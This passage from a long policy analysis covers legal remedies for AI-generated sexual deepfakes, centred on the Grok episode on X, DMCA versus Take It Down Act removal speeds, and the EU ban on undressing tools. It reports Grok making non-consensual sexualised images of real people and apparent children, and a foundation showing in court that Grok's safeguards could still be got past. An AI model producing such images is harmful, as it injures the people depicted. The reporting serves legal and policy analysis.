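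Critics object that prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt against users who can blame a hacker or a shared computer. Supporters usually reply that police can get evidence that a private plaintiff can't. Strahler's phone held the AI tools and about 2,400 images and videos that investigators flagged as depicting nudity, abuse or violence, and he pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also have less to prove when the offence is making an image. That advantage in gathering evidence depends, however, on police seeking and getting a warrant.

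Ms. Magazine's *Raped, Recorded, Shared—Then Abandoned by the System* (2026) describes a report by two campaign groups, Equality Now and the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, which found that American police routinely fail survivors of online sexual abuse. Police told Jacobs that her former boyfriend owned the photographs because she had given them to him. Citron and Franks argue that officers often turned victims away because no law clearly covered the conduct, and a specific offence removes that reason. It does not give police more investigators or the cooperation of foreign companies.

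Even a determined police force can struggle to get data from foreign platforms. South Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 58% of them, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime investigation team in Seoul, wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, which American and French authorities used against CFAKE.

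Undercover work can sometimes help when a platform doesn't respond to police, but it takes officers' time, and some offenders go undetected for years. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reports that a Seoul police officer allegedly made more than 400 explicit deepfakes of people he knew over more than two years while in the force.

The large number of teenage suspects is a harder objection for supporters of criminal law to answer. Cho said that many young suspects had treated the images as entertainment among friends and did not realise they were committing a serious offence. Punishment cannot deter people who don't know about it. Of the 573 suspects arrested in 2024, 94 were aged 10 to 13, too young for criminal punishment in South Korea.

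South Korean officials reply that most young suspects go through the juvenile justice system, and police are working with the education ministry to teach pupils that the images are illegal. In one 2026 case, police referred a high school student to prosecutors, without detaining him, for making and distributing deepfakes of three female classmates, and his school ordered him to transfer (The Asia Business Daily, *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*, 2026). Citron and Franks answer the general worry about too many crimes and too many prisoners by saying that the decision to criminalise should depend on how serious the harm is. That is a good reason to have the offence, but it doesn't settle what to do with a 14-year-old who commits it.

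American federal prosecutors rarely charge juveniles and usually leave them to the states. If they did charge a teenager under the Take It Down Act, his excuse that the picture was only a joke would matter more if it showed a classmate under 18 than if it showed his teacher. For the classmate, the prosecutor would have to prove that he meant to humiliate her or had one of the other motives the Act lists. For the teacher, proof that the picture had harmed her would be enough.

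## One episode pursued under many laws

The legal categories are hard to compare because each case usually involves a different harm. The Grok episode is a partial exception because regulators, prosecutors, a Dutch foundation and two American states all pursued the same group of companies over the same kind of image. Elon Musk announced on or around December 29, 2025 that users of X could have Grok edit pictures posted there, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). Users soon had it undress women and children in photographs they found on the platform. xAI builds and runs Grok. An Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, operates X in Europe, and the Texas company X Corp. operates it elsewhere. This division affected which laws could be used against which company.

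The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long criticised X, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted on X in that period, classified them with the help of an AI tool, and scaled up the results. Only 101 images in the sample appeared to show children, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. The sampling error for the 3 million figure is proportionally much smaller, because about 65% of the sample counted as sexualised.

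The definition was broad, however, and included people in swimwear. The researchers did not look at what users had asked for, so the total does not show how many of the people were real or had consented. It also leaves out images that users made in the separate Grok app or on its website and never posted on X.

The main actions against the companies were these, with days counted from December 29:

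| Date (day) | Who acted | Law used | Power available | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 (12) | Indonesia's communications ministry | Rules on online content and services | Block access | Access restored on conditions in February |
| January 11 (13) | Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications law | Block access | Access restored in January after X added safeguards |
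| January 12 (14) | Ofcom, the UK online-safety regulator | Online Safety Act | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue; ask a court to block X | Open, with no provisional finding announced |
| January 14 (16) | California's attorney general | State consumer and intimate-image laws | Sue for penalties and court orders | No lawsuit by late November |
| January 26 (28) | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover; accept binding commitments | Undecided |
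| February 3 (36) | UK privacy regulator | UK version of the GDPR | Fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover; order changes | No decision announced |
| February 3 (36) | Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Search offices, question executives, bring charges | Under investigation |
| February 17 (50) | Irish data protection authority | GDPR | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover; order changes | No decision announced |
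| March 26 (87) | Amsterdam court, at a foundation's request | GDPR and Dutch tort law | Order with daily penalties | Order issued; no appeal publicly known |
| November 23 (329) | Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection law | Civil penalties, court orders, surrender of gains | Lawsuits just filed |

Officials sometimes combined legal categories. In Brazil, the consumer protection agency, the data protection authority and federal prosecutors jointly gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok from producing such images (Jahangir, 2026, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*). No authority in the table relied on property law.

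### What changed Grok

Opening a case did not by itself change what Grok would do. The companies say xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of children on January 4 and restricted image generation to paying users on or around January 9. On January 14, X announced measures to stop the Grok account on X from putting real people into revealing clothing, and on January 20 xAI tightened the safeguards again. All four steps came before the first court order, and the first two came before any of the actions in the table.

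Official pressure may still have played a part. Ofcom contacted X on January 5 to demand an explanation, a week before it opened its formal case. Musk had at first laughed at the images and praised the growth in X's users, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Public anger, the prospect of fines and the risk of losing advertisers all pushed in the same direction, so nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed.

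Of these actions, the blocks appear most closely linked to a change by X. Malaysia restored access after X introduced additional safety measures, and Indonesia made reopening depend on better content moderation and formal registration as a service provider. But X was tightening Grok worldwide at the time, so the change in Malaysia may have been coming anyway. A block also takes a general chatbot away from everyone in the country, including people who use it for unobjectionable purposes.

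India warned X instead. X reported that it had blocked more than 3,500 pieces of content and deleted over 600 accounts, but officials were reportedly dissatisfied because X had not addressed the policy failures behind the images.

Reporters and campaigners kept finding gaps in the safeguards. On January 16, two days after X's announcement, *The Guardian* reported that the newspaper could still make videos of real, clothed women stripping to bikinis and post them on X. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a *Wired* investigation in June found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. By then, SpaceX had estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

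An investigation can also change a company's conduct without reaching a finding. Ofcom discovered that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X that should have been restricted to adults. X's Irish company fixed this after Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the case.

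### Why the public cases remain open

Ofcom's first difficulty was the scope of the Online Safety Act, which covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act covered Grok's images on X because other users could see them. It generally does not cover an image that someone makes alone in the separate Grok app unless the image is pornographic, in which case the service must keep it from children. Ofcom (2026) therefore said on February 3 that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok. The UK privacy regulator, which faced no such limit, opened its inquiry into X and xAI the same day.

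Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok over the next two months, using accounts and devices it managed, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. In October it set aside X's duties to protect children from pornography and focused on illegal content. Before Ofcom can fine X, it has to issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It can also ask a court to block the platform, but it described the legal threshold as high and said it would not use the power routinely.

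The European Commission is examining X's management of risk. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X had to include it in its reports. If the Commission agrees, the omission could itself support a finding against X, without proof of who made any particular picture.

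In January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, but saw no need for immediate action at the time because X was trying to adjust its filters, according to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. When the Commission opened its case, national regulators lost the power to enforce the Digital Services Act over the same suspected violations, so none of them could use the act to move faster.

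Ten months is not unusually long for the Commission. It opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and two years later fined the company €120 million over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. It opened a case against Meta over fraudulent advertisements in April 2024 and announced only preliminary findings on December 3, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

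Paris prosecutors were already investigating X when Grok's editing feature appeared. They began in January 2025 with suspicions about the platform's algorithms and later added sexual deepfakes and suspected complicity in spreading child sexual abuse material. On February 3 they searched X's French offices with support from Europol, the EU's police agency, and asked Musk to attend a voluntary interview in April. *Le Monde* reported in March that they suspected him of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. A search can uncover internal messages that a private plaintiff would struggle to obtain, but the prosecutors would still need evidence of criminal intent, and a search does not require X to add filters to Grok.

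### How a Dutch foundation got an order

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, went to court instead. Reports to it had surged after the editing feature appeared, and it concluded that regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). On February 4 it wrote to xAI and X demanding that they stop, and at first received no answer. On February 19 it applied to the Amsterdam District Court for interim relief, a fast procedure for urgent cases. The court set a hearing for March 12, and the judge ruled on March 26, 50 days after the letter.

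Offlimits' lawyers thought undressing tools broke many laws. Offlimits listed the right to privacy, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, the Dutch Criminal Code, civil law standards and portrait rights, which are part of the Dutch copyright statute. The claims in court rested on two of them, the GDPR and general tort law.

The GDPR gave the court jurisdiction over the claim about real people. Article 79 allows a suit against a controller in the country where the affected person lives, and the companies' privacy policies named xAI and X's Irish company as controllers for the data of people in the Netherlands. The judge applied this rule even though the plaintiff was a foundation rather than an affected person, a step that a higher court might want explained more fully. X Corp. was not a controller under those policies, so the judge took jurisdiction over it under a Dutch rule that lets a court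 hear closely connected claims together.

The GDPR also made the images unlawful, because Grok had not checked whether the people in them consented.

This reasoning did not cover sexual images of children who might not exist, because privacy law protects only identifiable people. The judge relied instead on Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, under which conduct can be wrongful if it violates unwritten standards of proper behaviour. Enabling users to generate child sexual abuse material violated those standards. The foundation could therefore bring a civil claim without an identifiable victim.

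Dutch collective-action law gave Offlimits standing. Article 3:305a of the Civil Code lets a foundation sue to protect the similar interests of other people if the suit fits its stated purpose and it safeguards those interests adequately. The requirements are lighter for a public-interest claim that does not seek damages, so Offlimits did not have to name its supporters or show how many it had. If the teacher lived in the Netherlands, the order would protect her even if she had not sued and did not know about the case.

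The companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to settle the matter by consultation, as the collective-action law requires. The judge rejected this because the companies had not answered the foundation's letter until well after the foundation had served its summons.

### What the judge had to decide

Both sides agreed that Grok should not produce such images, so the dispute was over whether the January safeguards worked. Offlimits showed that on March 9 it could still generate a sexualised video of a real man from a photograph, without Grok checking for consent. A few days earlier, the companies' lawyers had categorically denied that this was possible. (The judge's reasoning puts the denial on the same day as the test, although the judgment's own account of the facts dates the letter to March 6.)

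The companies answered that they had repeated Offlimits' test and Grok had refused, but the judge was not persuaded. The companies had argued both that generating child sexual abuse material was impossible and that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. Their measures apparently did not apply to the standalone app. They had also never tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because the law prohibits such tests, which made their certainty harder to accept. Offlimits produced images of a girl who appeared to be about 14. The judge did not decide whether the images were illegal, but thought they showed that users could get past the intended limits.

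Offlimits therefore only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, not prove how often Grok failed. The companies could not dispel that doubt. Raising doubt is much easier than proving a crime or a pattern of deception, which helps explain why the case took only weeks.

The companies also argued, as xAI later did in the United States, that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that an order to prevent unlawful images does not depend on whether xAI is liable for them. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the appropriate party to prevent the images. The judge therefore avoided the difficult question of xAI's liability, and the ruling does not establish that xAI owes anyone compensation.

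Jahangir interprets the ruling in light of the Court of Justice's *Russmedia* judgment, which held an online marketplace responsible under the GDPR for an advertisement a user had posted. But the Amsterdam judgment does not cite *Russmedia*. The court relied on the companies' privacy policies to establish that they were controllers, a simpler route that works only where a company has written such a policy.

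The judge ordered each company to do something slightly different:

| Company | What it must not do |
|---|---|
| xAI | Generate or distribute images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent; produce, distribute or possess child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands |
| X's Irish company | Offer Grok on X while xAI is violating either ban |
| X Corp. | Offer Grok on X while xAI is violating the ban on undressing people living in the Netherlands |

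The order against X Corp. is narrower because the company does not offer services in the Netherlands. The judge held that undressing a Dutch resident in an image causes harm in the Netherlands wherever the image appears, but that a Dutch court cannot rule on images of fictional people distributed abroad.

Each company owes €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million, so the three together could owe at most €30 million. That is a serious sum for an ordinary business, but much less so for a group with SpaceX's resources. A company would reach its limit after 100 days and face no further penalty under the order.

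Offlimits (2026) argues that the order applies worldwide in practice. Grok does not check where the people in pictures live, so it cannot reliably refuse to undress Dutch residents without refusing to undress everyone. The argument makes technical sense, but the ban protects only people living in the Netherlands, so a woman in Spain could not enforce it.

The companies had ten working days from receiving the judgment to tell Offlimits how they had complied. There is no public sign that they appealed or that Offlimits collected a penalty, though either could have happened without being reported. The deepfakes that *Wired* found in June do not prove a violation, because the people in them may not have lived in the Netherlands.

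### The same privacy law in Dublin

The Irish data protection authority opened its inquiry into X's Irish company 13 days after Offlimits sent its letter. Both cases relied on the GDPR, but the foundation obtained an order after 50 days, while the Irish authority had announced no decision by December. The foundation and the authority had different tasks, so this comparison does not show that private enforcement is faster than public enforcement.

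The judge made a provisional decision about what the companies should do next. The Irish authority has to establish what X did and whether it violated the GDPR, then show a draft decision to other European authorities before it can impose a fine. It can penalise X for what happened in December and January, whereas the Amsterdam penalties apply only to violations after the order. Offlimits sued xAI directly, while the Irish authority is investigating the company that runs X in Europe.

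The Irish authority can act quickly. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. The authority might have tried something similar over the undressed images. By mid-February X said it had already fixed the problem, which may have made action seem less urgent. The Dutch judge heard the same assurance but did not believe it, because Offlimits presented tests that contradicted it.

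The Dutch result depended heavily on both the foundation's decision to run those tests and the legal category and local law. Offlimits needed the GDPR's jurisdiction rule, a Dutch statute that let it sue on behalf of others, and a general tort rule for images of invented children. A similar foundation in a country with stricter rules on standing might not have reached a hearing. In the United States it could not have relied on the GDPR, and X would probably have invoked Section 230. The Dutch result is also only one case, and nobody has shown that the order changed Grok more than xAI's own restrictions had.

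Virginia and Oregon filed their consumer suits, which mainly concern how the companies described and designed Grok, 242 days after the Dutch order. Baltimore had sued under its own consumer ordinance in the same week as the Amsterdam ruling, so the states' delay does not show that consumer law is slow.

### A ban on the tools themselves

While these cases continued, the European Union turned the complaint about Grok's safeguards into a product rule. After the surge of Grok images, negotiators added a ban on undressing tools to a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks*. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on March 26, the day of the Amsterdam judgment. The EU enacted the package in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the ban has applied since December 2, day 338.

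The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes three prohibitions, all covering non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, or put one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Deployers may not use AI systems to make it.

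The prohibition on missing safeguards matters most for a general image generator such as Grok. The safeguards must be "reasonable and adequate" to reliably prevent such images, taking into account misuse the company could foresee, and the company must correct misuse that it observes or that others report (IRIS Merlin, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the possible measures.

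Under a product rule, an authority can act before anyone has used the tool on the teacher. It does not have to find a misleading promise, as in a deception case, or prove that a company knowingly published a picture, as a federal prosecutor would in the United States. The maximum fine for violating one of the AI Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The standard is less strict than the Amsterdam order in one respect. A single undressed image of a Dutch resident could trigger a penalty under the order, whereas a company with adequate safeguards could escape punishment under the AI Act even if some images got through. xAI told the Dutch judge that nobody could guarantee perfect compliance, and that argument seems valid under the AI Act if the safeguards are good. Offlimits could probably also cite the Act's ban in a future Dutch lawsuit, because Dutch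 tort law covers violations of a statutory duty as well as of unwritten standards.

The ban probably would not cover the anonymous user who undressed the teacher, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. That leaves criminal law or a private suit as the ways to pursue him.

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop undressing apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, however, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement of the ban, but the companies behind such sites may have no office in Europe and little reason to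 respond to a regulator.

Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. Her objection is persuasive for Grok on X, because the Commission could already act against X for failing to assess the risk. It is weaker for a small undressing website, because the Digital Services Act's duties to assess systemic risk apply only to very large services. For such a site, the AI Act creates a new obligation.

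The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban already applies, so until the Commission completes the guidelines, companies that offer general image generators will have to judge for themselves which safeguards are adequate.

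## How fast each route removes material

The Grok cases mostly concerned what the tool would produce next, and even the quickest court order, obtained by the Dutch foundation, came 50 days after its first letter. The teacher's picture is already online, and she wants it removed before most of her pupils see it. Supporters of property law point out that copyright owners routinely get material off American platforms within about a day, without a lawyer or a judge. But they still have to show that ownership is the reason for the speed, because platforms might act just as quickly under any legal duty that made delay expensive.

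### The copyright procedure, step by step

Congress created the procedure in 1998, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and it now stands in Section 512 of the Copyright Act. It rests on a bargain known as a safe harbour. A company that hosts users' posts owes no money for the copyright infringements among them, provided that it removes infringing material when the owner complains and meets some other conditions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the steps, which in the teacher's case would run as follows:

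1. The colleague who took the staff photo, or someone acting for the colleague, sends a notice to the platform's registered agent. The notice identifies the photo and the post, gives contact details and a signature, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. The sender declares under penalty of perjury that they have the owner's authority.
2. The platform must remove the post "expeditiously". The statute sets no number of hours, though large companies generally have to act faster than small ones.
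3. The platform promptly tells the user who posted the picture.
4. The user may send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury that he believes the removal was a mistake. He must give his name, address and telephone number and accept the authority of a federal court.
5. The platform restores the post after 10 to 14 business days, unless the colleague tells it that they have sued the user.

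The colleague can send a notice without registering the copyright, but has to register an American photo before suing. To get the teacher's picture back online, a user would have to identify himself to the colleague, which few harassers are likely to do. The colleague can also ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the user. The teacher can use the procedure herself only if she acquires the copyright or acts as the colleague's agent.

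### Why a platform removes first

A platform can ignore a copyright notice, but it then loses the safe harbour for that post and has to defend any lawsuit on the merits. Loren (2014) argues that this gives companies an important incentive to comply automatically, since no neutral person assesses the owner's claim before the material comes down.

Platforms have a strong incentive to remove posts named in copyright notices. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. If, to take invented odds, one ignored notice in a thousand led to the maximum award, ignoring a notice would cost the platform $150 on average, before legal fees. Removing the post takes a few minutes of somebody's time, or less if software does it. The user may be annoyed but cannot recover damages for a good-faith removal if the platform follows the counter-notice steps. Even if half of all notices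 were mistaken, the average cost of ignoring one would still be $75.

Until May 2026, the same calculation for the teacher's own complaint gave roughly zero, because Section 230 blocked her privacy claims against the platform and no federal law required it to remove the picture.

The Supreme Court has since weakened the threat of liability behind copyright notices. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, record companies had sued an internet provider over its subscribers' piracy. The Court held that a company is not liable merely because it knows some customers will use its service to infringe. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion makes a provider liable only if it designed its product for infringement or actively encouraged infringement. The Congressional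 Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* concludes that copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold online platforms and AI companies liable for what users do.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026), which also interprets the decision as covering social media. A company has little reason to qualify for protection from a liability it no longer faces. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie still expects most services to keep following the takedown rules as extra protection. That seems likely in the short run, because the decision gave no outright immunity and the large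 platforms have already built their takedown systems.

### The Michigan audit

The best evidence on speed predates both that ruling and the Take It Down Act. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of reporting a fake nude to X. They generated nude pictures of five fictional women and used facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that no face matched a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, 50 posts in all, with hashtags such as "#porn" and no caption.

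X removed none of the 50 posts on its own. Ten to twelve days after posting, the researchers began reporting the 25 posts from five of the accounts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, writing as the woman in each picture. A week later they reported the other 25 as copyright infringements. They kept the messages as similar as the forms allowed. The nudity reports began "This is a photo of me" and the copyright reports began "I own the copyright to this photo", and both refused consent and asked X to remove the picture immediately.

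X took down all 25 of the pictures reported under copyright. Removal took 20.3 hours on average, with the fastest at about 13 hours and none longer than 25. In the three weeks that the researchers watched, X took down none of the 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity. It also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and emailed each one about the report. The five accounts in the nudity group were neither suspended nor notified, although X's policy called for immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity.

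The effective sample is smaller than 50 posts because X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of any one woman within minutes of each other, probably by handling reports in batches. But even counting each of the ten accounts as one observation, a split this clean between two groups of five would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so sampling error is not the main worry.

The setting limits the result more. X is one company, whose owner had loosened its moderation, and a platform with a better-staffed safety team might have acted on the nudity reports. The posts averaged about eight views, so probably only the reports drew X's attention to them. The nudity form also asked for an official ID, which no one could provide for an invented woman. If X ignored those reports because it couldn't verify the sender, a real victim with an ID might have had more success. X was less careful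 with the copyright reports, which gave randomly generated street addresses.

X also seems not to have checked whether anybody owned the pictures. American law does not recognise copyright in an image that software made without a human author, so the copyright claims in the audit were probably invalid, yet X honoured them within a day. X therefore acted quickly because its procedure responds to a claim of ownership, whether or not the claim is valid.

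The audit compared a property claim backed by federal law with a privacy complaint backed only by X's own policy. It is good evidence that X acted faster under legal pressure, but it cannot show that property law gets material removed faster than a privacy or consumer law with similar force would, and the researchers do not say that it does. In the university news article *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), the lead author's explanation is that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies".

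Two other facts also suggest that fast removal depends on notice rules rather than on the property label. The right of publicity is property in many states, but no federal statute attaches a notice procedure to it, so the teacher cannot use it to trigger a removal deadline. In the 2018 Romanian case, Russmedia removed a false sexual advertisement within an hour of the victim's request, though she had no property claim. European law already exposed hosts to liability if they ignored a notice of illegal content. One company's quick response proves little, but it shows that a platform can act fast when the victim has no property claim.

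Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the audit. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a November study of Grok images on X, still cited the 2024 result as its evidence that X's reporting system could fail badly. The study did not test reporting, and its data came from posts made between February 19 and March 27, 2026, before the new federal duty applied.

### The 48-hour duty

The Take It Down Act supplies what X's nudity policy lacked in 2024. Since May 19, 2026, a platform has had to offer a removal process and act on valid requests. Compared with copyright notices, the rules are these:

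| | Copyright notice | Take It Down Act request |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send it | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown, or someone she authorises |
| What the sender declares | Authority to act for the owner, under penalty of perjury | A good-faith belief that the image is not consensual |
| Time allowed | "Expeditiously" | As soon as possible, and within 48 hours |
| Other copies | Those the notice allows the platform to find | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
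| Uploader's reply | Counter-notice | None in the Act |
| Risk of ignoring it | A lawsuit by the owner, without the safe harbour | FTC action, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |

The teacher does not need her colleague's help or an account on the platform. Her signed request must say where the picture is and how to reach her, and include any information that helps show she did not consent. She does not have to prove that the user meant to harm her, though a prosecutor might have to. She also avoids a risk of the copyright route, in which X gives the complainant's full name, email address and street address to the user who posted the picture.

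The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute, which broadly requires exposed private parts or sexual conduct. Many of the Grok pictures, which put women in bikinis, would fall outside that definition. Platforms have to look only for "known identical copies", so a cropped or recoloured version may require a second request. The Act covers services that mainly host users' content and sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, but not email or broadband providers.

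A platform could take the full 48 hours, obey the law and still leave the picture up while most viewers were looking at it. Research that Qiwei and colleagues cite suggests that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. In the audit, X took about 20 hours on average to act on copyright notices. The 48 hours also run from the request, and the teacher may not learn of the picture for days.

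The Act's incentives otherwise resemble those of Section 512. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator, a publication on online deception, that the short deadline, large fines and protection for mistaken removals push a company to "just remove it, remove it, remove it". That pressure helps the teacher but also encourages false requests.

But the pressure depends on the FTC, because the Act gives the teacher no right to sue the platform for missing the deadline. If a company thinks one in a thousand ignored requests will end in the maximum penalty, ignoring hers costs it $53 on average, which is probably more than removal costs. The average falls to 53 cents if the company thinks the odds are one in 100,000.

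### The FTC's first steps

A week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty (FTC, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the agency opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore requests or offer no way to make them. Its guide for businesses recommends giving every request a tracking number and telling the person who made it what happened to it.

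The twelve warning letters to undressing services followed. In the letter, dated May 20, the FTC (2026) said its staff had reason to believe the site was a covered platform and had no process for removal requests. The agency asked the company to get in touch within 48 hours to discuss a plan to comply, and said the letter was not a formal finding of a violation. The demand fits the business poorly, because a site could satisfy it by adding a complaints form and still make fake nude images of people for its customers.

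By early December the FTC had announced no lawsuit against a platform for breaking the removal duty. The closest case came in October, when a federal court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics, a firm that sold help to victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The FTC (2026) alleges that the firm misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. This is an ordinary deception case and does not involve late removal. The FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) also announced a December event to teach librarians about the law.

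The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group that briefed the FTC before the deadline, is more enthusiastic. Its *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) says the Act is being enforced. But its main examples, James Strahler's conviction and the seizure of the CFAKE domains, came from the criminal provisions. For the platform duty, it could cite only the letters and the complaints website.

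The lack of a lawsuit after six months doesn't show that the duty is failing, because the FTC has to collect complaints and investigate before it can sue, and platforms may be complying. The public record isn't enough to tell good compliance from weak enforcement.

Independent checks have so far covered only the reporting forms. Indicator examined 16 apps and platforms three times between May 12 and May 19 and found a way to report a fake nude on all of them except Apple. Several of these options worked only for logged-in users. On Bluesky, a social network, the option was under "Adult content" and seemed to require a profile, although the FTC says the Act protects people whether or not they have an account. In a review reported by Indicator, Cornell Tech student Rachel Keels found that ads for paid removal services can push the official forms down in search results.

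X did comparatively well in this check. It has a dedicated option on each post and a form for people without an account, and in *US Take It Down Act* it promises removal within 48 hours. But X also had a form and a policy promising action in 2024, and none of the nudity reports in the audit led to any action. Only a test that follows requests through to removal could show whether the new form works better.

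### Removing one picture and stopping the generator

A removal request does not affect the tool that made the picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. Even if all of them had met the Act's definition, somebody would have had to find each one and request its removal while Grok kept making more. Qiwei Li, the audit's lead author, says in Hindi's article that the law "still leaves survivors doing the work", including starting again when a picture reappears on a new site.

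Hashing can save victims some of the work of reporting images. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, and services such as StopNCII share hashes so that participating platforms can block copies of a picture when someone tries to upload them. But an edited copy can get past the filter, and a newly generated picture has no hash on file. Much of this material also circulates in private groups, where the victim never sees it and so cannot report it.

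The British Online Safety Act falls between the two approaches. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that the Act centres on platforms' duties to reduce risk, whereas the American statute relies on removal after notice. A platform covered by the Act must therefore act before the teacher complains, but enforcing that duty can be slow, as Ofcom's open case against X shows.

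Rules aimed at the generator, such as the Amsterdam order and the EU's new ban, prevent new pictures from being made. They are slow to obtain and easier to attack in court because they restrict a product with lawful uses. Minnesota passed a ban on undressing technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. In *nudify*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) condemns undressing apps and Grok's part in the episode but thinks the law is so broad that xAI has a good First Amendment case.

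A copyright notice does not help at this stage, even if platforms respond to it quickly. It can remove a stored copy of the staff photo from an undressing site, but the user can upload the photo again or use another. The teacher needs the fast remedy to remove the existing picture and the slow one to prevent the next, and the two will probably come from different laws.

### What would settle the question

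The most useful test would be to report similar pictures on several platforms at the same time, through the copyright form, the Take It Down Act form and each platform's ordinary nudity policy. If platforms removed pictures as quickly under the Act as under copyright, and more slowly under the ordinary policy, legal duty would explain the speed, and treating the picture as property would not add to it. If copyright were much faster than the Act, the reason could be ownership, the owner's power to sue, or platforms' 28 years of practice at handling copyright notices.

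Repeating the Michigan design would be awkward, because an invented woman is not an identifiable individual under the Act, and a volunteer who agreed to the posting could not honestly call it non-consensual. Real requests would be better evidence, and victims' organisations could record when they sent each one and when the picture disappeared. Selfies would allow the fairest comparison, because the person shown usually owns the copyright and can use either route. Platforms that follow the FTC's advice on tracking numbers will have even better records, which the agency could demand in an investigation.

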